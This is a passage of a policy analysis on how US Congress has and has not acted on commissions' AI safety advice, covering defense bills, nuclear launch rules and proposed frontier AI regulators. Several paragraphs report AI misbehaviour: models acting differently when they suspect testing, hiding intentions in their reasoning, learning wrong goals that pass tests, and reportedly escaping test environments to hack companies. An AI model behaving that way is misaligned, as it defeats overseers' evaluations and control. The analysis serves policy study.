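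Section 5301 gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework and define the properties of trustworthy AI, including safety, robustness and interpretability. NIST published the framework in January 2023, almost exactly on time. It helps an organization decide who is responsible for an AI system's risks and how to find, measure and manage them, but it sets no minimum score for systems. The government later tested advanced models through the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created without legislation.

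The same act is the closest Congress has come to following NSCAI's advice on research. It authorized more money for AI research in general, which can include robustness and interpretability, but it didn't set aside money for either. In 2023 the National Science Foundation started a program of about $20 million on the safety of machine learning systems, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy, a private funder.

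### The law that cites NSCAI

The best evidence that NSCAI influenced safety law is the Advancing American AI Act, by Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman, which is part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA. The act required the White House budget office to consider NSCAI's "Key Considerations" when writing guidance on how agencies use AI. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to adopt policies that take account of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

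The budget office issued fairly demanding guidance in March 2024, although it was required only to consider the guide and could have complied without following it. Agencies had to assess an AI system's impact before using it in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025 but kept impact assessments and advance testing for "high-impact" uses. NSCAI's influence on these requirements is hard to judge because President Biden's 2023 executive order had also called for the guidance.

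The rules mostly don't apply to the agencies NSCAI was created to advise. The act exempts the intelligence agencies, and the budget office's guidance doesn't cover national security systems. A civilian office that uses AI to screen benefit claims has to assess the effect on applicants. These rules don't require a similar assessment when an intelligence agency uses AI to choose surveillance targets, though the agency's own policies may.

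The guidance also comes closest to NSCAI's proposal for a full-time, senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security. Since 2024 it has required agencies to name a chief AI officer. But these officers promote AI as well as manage its risks, and the 2025 version emphasizes promotion. An official who must also speed up adoption could easily treat responsible AI as a part-time job, the problem NSCAI wanted to fix.

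### Nuclear launch, talks and gene synthesis

NSCAI's call for a public commitment to human control of nuclear launches fared best. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision.

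Congress followed in December 2024 with section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. The section doesn't ban any system or withhold any money. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an automated system without meaningful human control. Its sponsors, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, cited NSCAI's recommendation.

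The advice cost little to follow and matched existing policy, so its success is a poor guide to how Congress would treat safety advice that costs money or restricts companies.

Talks with rivals don't need a law. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the United States had suspended its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NSCAI's more specific ideas, such as rules for how autonomous ships should behave near each other, don't appear to have become formal agreements.

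The Biden administration issued a gene synthesis screening framework for federally funded research in 2024, a year before NSCEB's report. NSCEB wanted screening extended to all companies, but Congress doesn't appear to have done this.

NSCEB's recommendations on data had more success in Congress. According to ETO, a Georgetown University project that collects AI laws, a section of the fiscal 2026 NDAA gives the Pentagon a year to set requirements for storing biological data from the research it funds, so that AI can use the data. These requirements and the section's tiered cybersecurity and access controls resemble what NSCEB recommended. Congress has thus made it easier for AI systems to learn from biological data but has not required every DNA company to check its orders.

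### Assessing AI models at the Pentagon

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed. In the fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered a system for checking the models themselves.

Section 1533 requires a team led by the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy.

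*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out the deadlines. The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to create the team. The framework is due a year later, and the department has until January 1, 2028, to finish assessing its major AI systems. In early December 2026, the framework was not yet due, and the Pentagon was not yet required to have assessed any models under it.

Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so some of the models in use today may be obsolete before anyone assesses them. On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered national security agencies, including the Pentagon, to revise their procurement processes within 120 days so they could acquire the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the Pentagon's assessment framework is due.

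Congress also left gaps in coverage. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. A powerful model that 50 specialists use to plan cyberattacks might not qualify, even though a chatbot that helps thousands of people write emails would. Basumallik and colleagues note that it isn't clear how far the framework applies to smaller systems. Congress also set no minimum performance level. This avoids writing standards into law that would soon be outdated, but it lets the Pentagon decide what performance is acceptable.

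Congress did not list alignment among the topics for the framework. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the national security think tank CNAS, explains why ordinary testing may miss misalignment. A system that has learned the wrong goal can do well in tests if the right goal would produce the same behavior there. The paper contrasts this with conventional software, whose rules engineers can trace. Greater capability usually helps a system that is merely unreliable, but it may make a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets better at hitting them.

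A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. An assessment framework based only on test results could certify such a model without detecting this difference in behavior.

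CNAS also warns against punishing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, because developers might then train it to hide them. A Pentagon buyer who rejected every model with a suspicious line in its reasoning could therefore make the next model harder to check.

The same law loosened some testing. Kraus points to Section 218, which aims to "enhance agility" by creating an alternative path for testing and evaluating new software programs. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, since NSCAI itself thought the old methods unsuitable for AI. But the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cutting its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

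Section 1533 closely resembles NSCAI's advice on testing, but it came almost five years later, after the arrival of ChatGPT. Neither Basumallik and colleagues nor the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) traces the section to a commission. By 2025 the Pentagon had its own reason to want a common way to assess models, because it was giving them to staff throughout the department.

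### The committee on advanced AI

Section 1535 of the same law required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

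The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing, and work out how to defend against their AI.

In the eight safety sections Kraus discusses, the clause closest to addressing loss of control requires the committee to assess the effects of advanced AI on commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The committee must also propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". Both duties concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, so they would cover a battle-planning system that officers could not overrule, but not a commercial model that escaped from the company training it.

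The wording probably came from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. On July 31, 2025, Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill has the same April 1 deadline as the final law and a nearly identical opening sentence.

No commission appears to have proposed this committee. The USCC called for a program to build AGI eight months before Rounds's bill, which may have made the subject more respectable in Congress, but it did not ask for a study of the risks. A closer precedent is NSCAI's 2020 recommendation for a steering committee on emerging technology, whose leaders would include the deputy secretary and the vice chairman. Congress authorized a version of it in the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Rounds's staff may have borrowed the format, though the Pentagon has also used such committees for other subjects.

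As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee. It may have done so without saying so publicly, since the law doesn't require an announcement. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be made public.

The committee may have met only three or four times by then, and Congress gave it no staff or budget. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described its members as "top brass". Such people have the authority to change policy but little time to study it, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that they will hand the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle hard disagreements. The committee continues until the end of 2027, but it isn't required to produce anything specific after the report.

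In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the committee and requested a briefing within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wanted the committee to identify China's leading AI figures, examine Chinese security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage frontier models. These questions are reasonable, but if they set the agenda, the committee may spend most of its few meetings on China when it could be studying loss of control.

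### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The most demanding AI safety provisions yet are in the Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which was not law by early December 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, a Senate motion to move toward debate on the committee's bill failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

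The Senate committee's text would write much of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it off. The weapon would need fail-safes and would have to record how it selected targets. Testers would have to try it against adversaries who adapt, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

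The committee also wants to prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would turn NSCAI's best-known safety recommendation from a policy into a ban. But Liang notes that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A president could still have only minutes to question a list of targets that AI had chosen.

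This goes further than NSCAI did on conventional weapons, for which the commission relied on the Pentagon's existing procedures. Congress has increased its oversight with each bill. In fiscal 2024 it required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on autonomous weapons. A year later it added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and in fiscal 2026 it required written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. The Senate text would be the first of these measures to limit what the Pentagon may do.

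Liang finds that the text largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also had a bill, and her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) argues that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should rest with the commander in chief. Slotkin voted against the committee's defense bill, but her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) lists the AI Guardrails Act among the bill's provisions. Reed had nominated Robert Work to NSCAI in 2018 and so surely knew of its advice, but that is weak evidence that his bill came from it.

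A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a more immediate cause, and it seems to have done more to produce a proposed ban in four months than NSCAI's report had in five years. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate's limits to the dispute in its headline.

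The House version is less specific. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons directive, including procedures for identifying the humans who authorize, supervise and end an attack. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Both chambers have proposed incident reporting, so it may have a better chance of becoming law than the nuclear ban. In 2023, NAIAC suggested cataloging AI incidents across the government, not just in the military.

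Both bills also push for faster adoption. The House draft includes a framework for deploying new models rapidly, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the department to use AI agents "at scale and speed", but with security standards. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would make preparing for AGI a lasting duty of the chief digital and AI officer, whereas the steering committee ends in 2027. The NDAA could also weaken safety rules. Basumallik and colleagues expect that it may be used for another attempt to override state AI laws, after negotiators dropped one from the fiscal 2026 bill.

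### Whether Congress rejected the safety advice

There is little sign that Congress considered the commissions' safety proposals and turned them down. Much of NSCAI's safety advice was for agencies or diplomats and didn't need a law. The commission never proposed that Congress require safety tests for commercial models or set a budget for alignment research.

ETO counts 37 AI-related sections in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Kraus discusses eight of them (22%) under safety, security and oversight, and safety accounted for a similar share (20%) of the headings in NSCAI's executive summary. This gives no support to the idea that Congress filtered out safety advice, which should have made safety's share of the laws smaller than its share of the recommendations. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Kraus used a broad meaning of safety and most of the 37 sections probably have no connection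 to a commission.

The two kinds of provision differ more in strength. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and 18 months to write its framework for assessing other models. It authorized $150 million a year for two years to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, a subject the USCC had also made recommendations on. It gave the committee on advanced AI no money. Some of the difference is reasonable, since banning a named product is much easier than working out how to test a new technology.

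Ambitious recommendations on competitiveness also failed. Congress did not create the AGI program that the USCC recommended, and it has given the National Science Foundation far less money than it authorized in 2022. Nobody has published a breakdown of the enacted recommendations into safety and competitiveness, so the two enactment rates can't be compared.

NSCEB's gene synthesis proposal is the fairest test of how Congress treats demanding safety advice, because it would impose enforceable duties on private companies. Congress has enacted about half of NSCEB's recommendations at least in part, but apparently not this one. It could still do so, since the proposal is less than two years old and bills on difficult subjects often take longer than that to pass.

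## Evidence from bills and proposals for a new AI commission

In June 2023 a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a commission on how to regulate AI. In March 2026 two senators proposed a commission on what AI will do to the economy. Neither bill has become law, but each proposed charter shows what its sponsors wanted advice on. The 2023 bill dealt much more with the dangers of AI.

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA), Ken Buck (R-CO), and Anna Eshoo (D-CA) introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) in the House. Senators Mark Warner (D-VA) and Mike Rounds introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

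| | National AI Commission Act | Economy of the Future Commission Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Propose binding rules for AI | Propose laws in response to AI's economic effects |
| Members | 20, half chosen by each party | 14: 10 chosen by congressional leaders, plus 4 deputy cabinet secretaries without votes |
| First report | 6 months after the last appointment | 7 months after enactment |
| Final report | 6 months after the first, with a follow-up a year later | 13 months after enactment |
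| Subpoena power | No | Yes |
| Budget | None stated | $5.25 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In a Senate committee |

### The 2023 bill on regulation

The first task of the commission proposed in the 2023 bill was to make sure that the United States was using regulation to reduce "the risks and possible harms" of AI, and the second was to protect American leadership in AI. By contrast, NSCAI's main task under its charter was to advance the technology. The 2023 bill doesn't mention China.

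It doesn't contain the word "safety" either, although it is more about safety than the charter of any of the five existing bodies. It uses "aligned" to describe AI that fits "values shared by all Americans", which is closer to the legal and political sense in NSCAI's guide than to alignment as a technical problem.

The most forward-looking duty was to study whether the government could oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose". The commission also had to classify uses of AI as posing unacceptable, high or limited, or minimal risk, much as the European Union was then doing in its AI Act. Classifying by use suits software that screens job applicants better than a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and could be dangerous inside the company that trains it before anyone has used it.

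The commission would have had little power to investigate. If a company had refused to hand over its test results, the commissioners could only have notified the relevant committees and investigators.

Eshoo called the bill "an important first step" in the announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, hoped it would give the public a part in national AI strategy. Six Democrats and five Republicans eventually sponsored it, but LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no action after the bill went to the House science committee the day it was introduced. The law firm Mintz (2023) doubted its prospects early on, because House leaders had not signaled support and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had just announced a separate strategy for AI legislation.

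Lieu has since worked through the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which is a party body rather than a congressional commission. It planned to propose its own framework by the end of 2026, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

### The 2026 bill on the economy

Warner and Rounds wanted estimates of how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, and how it will affect federal tax revenue. The final report would recommend laws on AI education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes, and on "maintaining global competitiveness in key industries". The commission would also look at energy for data centers, manufacturing and a national strategy for investing in AI research.

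The word "safety" appears in this bill only in connection with the social safety net and transportation, and the transportation item covers the reliability of self-driving vehicles. The bill leaves out misuse, escalation and loss of control, even on topics where they would naturally come up. For example, the commission would study how open-weight models could help small businesses and make government more efficient, but not the misuse of models that nobody can recall. It would also study the need for cloud laboratories, but the bill doesn't tell it to consider who might use them to make something dangerous.

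The sponsors may still have considered those dangers. Rounds had already introduced the bill that probably led to the Pentagon's committee on AGI, and he may have preferred to deal with the dangers through that committee.

This commission would be stronger in some ways than the one Lieu proposed. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, and the bill appropriates the $5.25 million, so it wouldn't have to wait for a separate spending act. But it would be less evenly balanced between the parties. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each choose three voting members, and the two minority leaders would each choose two. A party that controlled both chambers would have six of the ten votes, enough to approve a report alone, although the bill calls for "consensus" recommendations.

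The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 and does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Warner and Rounds would have to reintroduce it.

### Baird's proposal for a commission on AI risk

Zoë Baird, who had advised the secretary of commerce on technology in the Biden administration, proposed a commission about the dangers themselves on October 23, 2026. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she argued that industries don't normally lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. Since AI developers were doing both, she thought the debate over whether the government should act ought to be over. The commission would work out how, by answering four questions:

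- What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities does it need to build? The government's center for evaluating AI models is part of NIST, which develops standards and isn't a regulator. Baird also wanted to know what emergency action the government could take in the meantime.
- What are the companies that develop and deploy AI responsible for, and how should the government enforce those responsibilities?
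- How should developers, federal agencies and allied countries share information, so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
- Which international agreements are most urgent? Baird included agreements with China, which she thought had its own reasons to avoid "the loss of human control".

The last question goes further than NSCAI, which wanted talks with China about avoiding an accidental war. Baird's commission would consider how the two countries could avoid losing control of AI.

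All four questions are about how to govern AI, and none is about how likely people are to lose control of it or whether any test could give reliable warning. This may be sensible, because the legislators and former officials Baird wanted as members would be better at designing an agency than at judging alignment research. But the right powers for the agency depend partly on the answers to those technical questions, so the commission would need the independent experts on Baird's membership list to answer them.

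Baird gave the commission six months to produce its first report, but her precedents don't support that timetable very well. In 1994, five years after the Berlin Wall fell, Congress created one of them, the commission on the future of the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. It reported in 1996. Baird credits it with turning attention to terrorism years before most Americans understood the threat, but its advice did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission on those attacks took 20 months.

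In Baird's account, the fast work came from a private task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then ran. Within six months it had a plan for intelligence agencies to share information while protecting civil liberties. Agencies began to carry out parts of the plan before the official commission had finished. This is decent evidence that a small expert group can be useful quickly, but the task force didn't have to wait for Congress to create it.

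Baird hoped a new Congress would have the commission's advice by spring 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have introduced a bill to create it. If Congress passed one in mid-January and took the 45 days that both earlier bills allowed for appointing members, a report due six months later would arrive around September.

### A committee that can write bills

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has also called for a joint select committee (a temporary committee with members from both chambers) on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The fear is that such systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. The think tank's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively".

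If time is short, a joint committee that can write bills has a clear advantage over a commission. A legislator has to sponsor a commission's advice, which then goes to committees whose members may have had no part in the work. Legislators on a joint committee could hold the hearings, negotiate the text and defend it on the floor themselves. The committee would also be easier to create, because a commission requires a law, while the two chambers can set up a joint committee without the president's signature.

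Senator Elissa Slotkin made a similar proposal on December 7, calling for a joint committee "with full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, like the one Congress had for nuclear energy in the 1940s (Slotkin 2026). No committee can pass a law, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers for a vote, which most joint committees can't do. An AI committee could do the same only if Congress gave it that power.

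Existing committees would probably resist losing some of their control over AI. Similar resistance is an obstacle to the single cybersecurity committees that the Solarium Commission recommended.

A committee with the power to write bills may still produce poor results or none. Congress abolished the atomic energy committee in 1977, after critics had complained for years that it promoted the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. In 2011 Congress guaranteed a joint select committee on the deficit a quick vote on any bill it produced, but its 12 members couldn't agree on one.

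A committee in one chamber would be simpler still. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Two months later, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating the best way to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

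### The frontier AI bills

Some legislators have proposed AI rules without first setting up a new commission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

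The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally.

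These proposals go well beyond what the commissions recommended. NSCAI's safety advice applied mostly to the government's own AI, and the USCC wanted permits only for certain uses of Chinese models. The SAFE AI Act deals directly with loss of control, which none of the commissions' main recommendations did. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require the company to keep people in charge. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Maloy, from Utah, is its only Republican backer.

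None of the three appears to draw on a commission. Hashim and colleagues mention no commission in their account of the bills, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mention none in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts, and Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The legislative text could still refer to a commission. But the sponsors of the 2023 bill on nuclear launches cited NSCAI, and these sponsors would probably have done the same if they thought a commission's support would win votes.

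### Whether a new commission would help

One objection to a new commission is that a six-month study would delay action that some lawmakers consider urgent. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "we can't wait". That same month, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

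Supporters of a commission can reply that Congress can keep legislating while the commission works. Lieu's bill included a statement that it was not meant to rule out other AI laws in the meantime. Baird wanted Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews right away. The record since 2023 gives this reply some support. If Lieu's bill had become law the day it was introduced, the commission's final report would have been due in August 2024 and its follow-up a year later. Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so waiting for the commission would not have delayed one.

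The case for a commission was easier to make in 2023, when there were fewer proposals for it to delay. Legislators now have detailed proposals, and any who would rather not vote on them could ask to hear from the experts first. A nonbinding statement that other laws are still welcome wouldn't stop them. The risk of delay would be smaller if Congress passed emergency powers first and had a commission advise on the permanent rules. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would leave enough time for that.

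Capture by industry is harder to prevent. Baird would include AI developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't. Lieu's bill listed four backgrounds for members, one of which was industry and workforce, and didn't let any background hold a majority, but ten of the 20 members could still have come from industry. Warner and Rounds would bar anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Taken literally, that would exclude almost everyone who works for an AI company or owns shares in one, and perhaps some academics with industry grants. The congressional leaders making the appointments would presumably decide how literally to take it.

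The same bill would make the commission's conduct difficult to check by exempting it from both open-government laws that EPIC used against NSCAI. It would also let the commission accept donated goods and services, though not money, so an AI company could provide free computing or analysis and the public would have no right to see the records. Lieu's bill has no such exemption, but it places the commission in the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover.

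Moving the work to a committee of legislators wouldn't remove the industry's influence either, since companies could lobby its members directly.

How useful a commission would be depends on what is holding Congress back. If many legislators don't understand the technology, expert advice could help a lot. Schiff, who had spent four years learning about AI from companies and researchers, wasn't sure that everyone in Congress had done the same. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) stress the shortage of votes. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, they wrote in October that even if Democrats controlled Congress, nothing would pass without some Republican votes.

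One of the main disputes is over state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan's support, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Many Democrats rejected it for that reason. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it. Experts could estimate what 50 sets of rules would cost AI companies, but how much power to leave to the states is a political choice. A commission that included legislators from both parties might be able to negotiate a deal, as NSCEB's four members from Congress did on a biotechnology bill.

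If the problem is a lack of knowledge, Congress could also hire its own staff. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which the Solarium Commission also wanted to restore. A permanent office could revise its advice with each new generation of models, whereas the commission that Warner and Rounds proposed would close 120 days after its final report.
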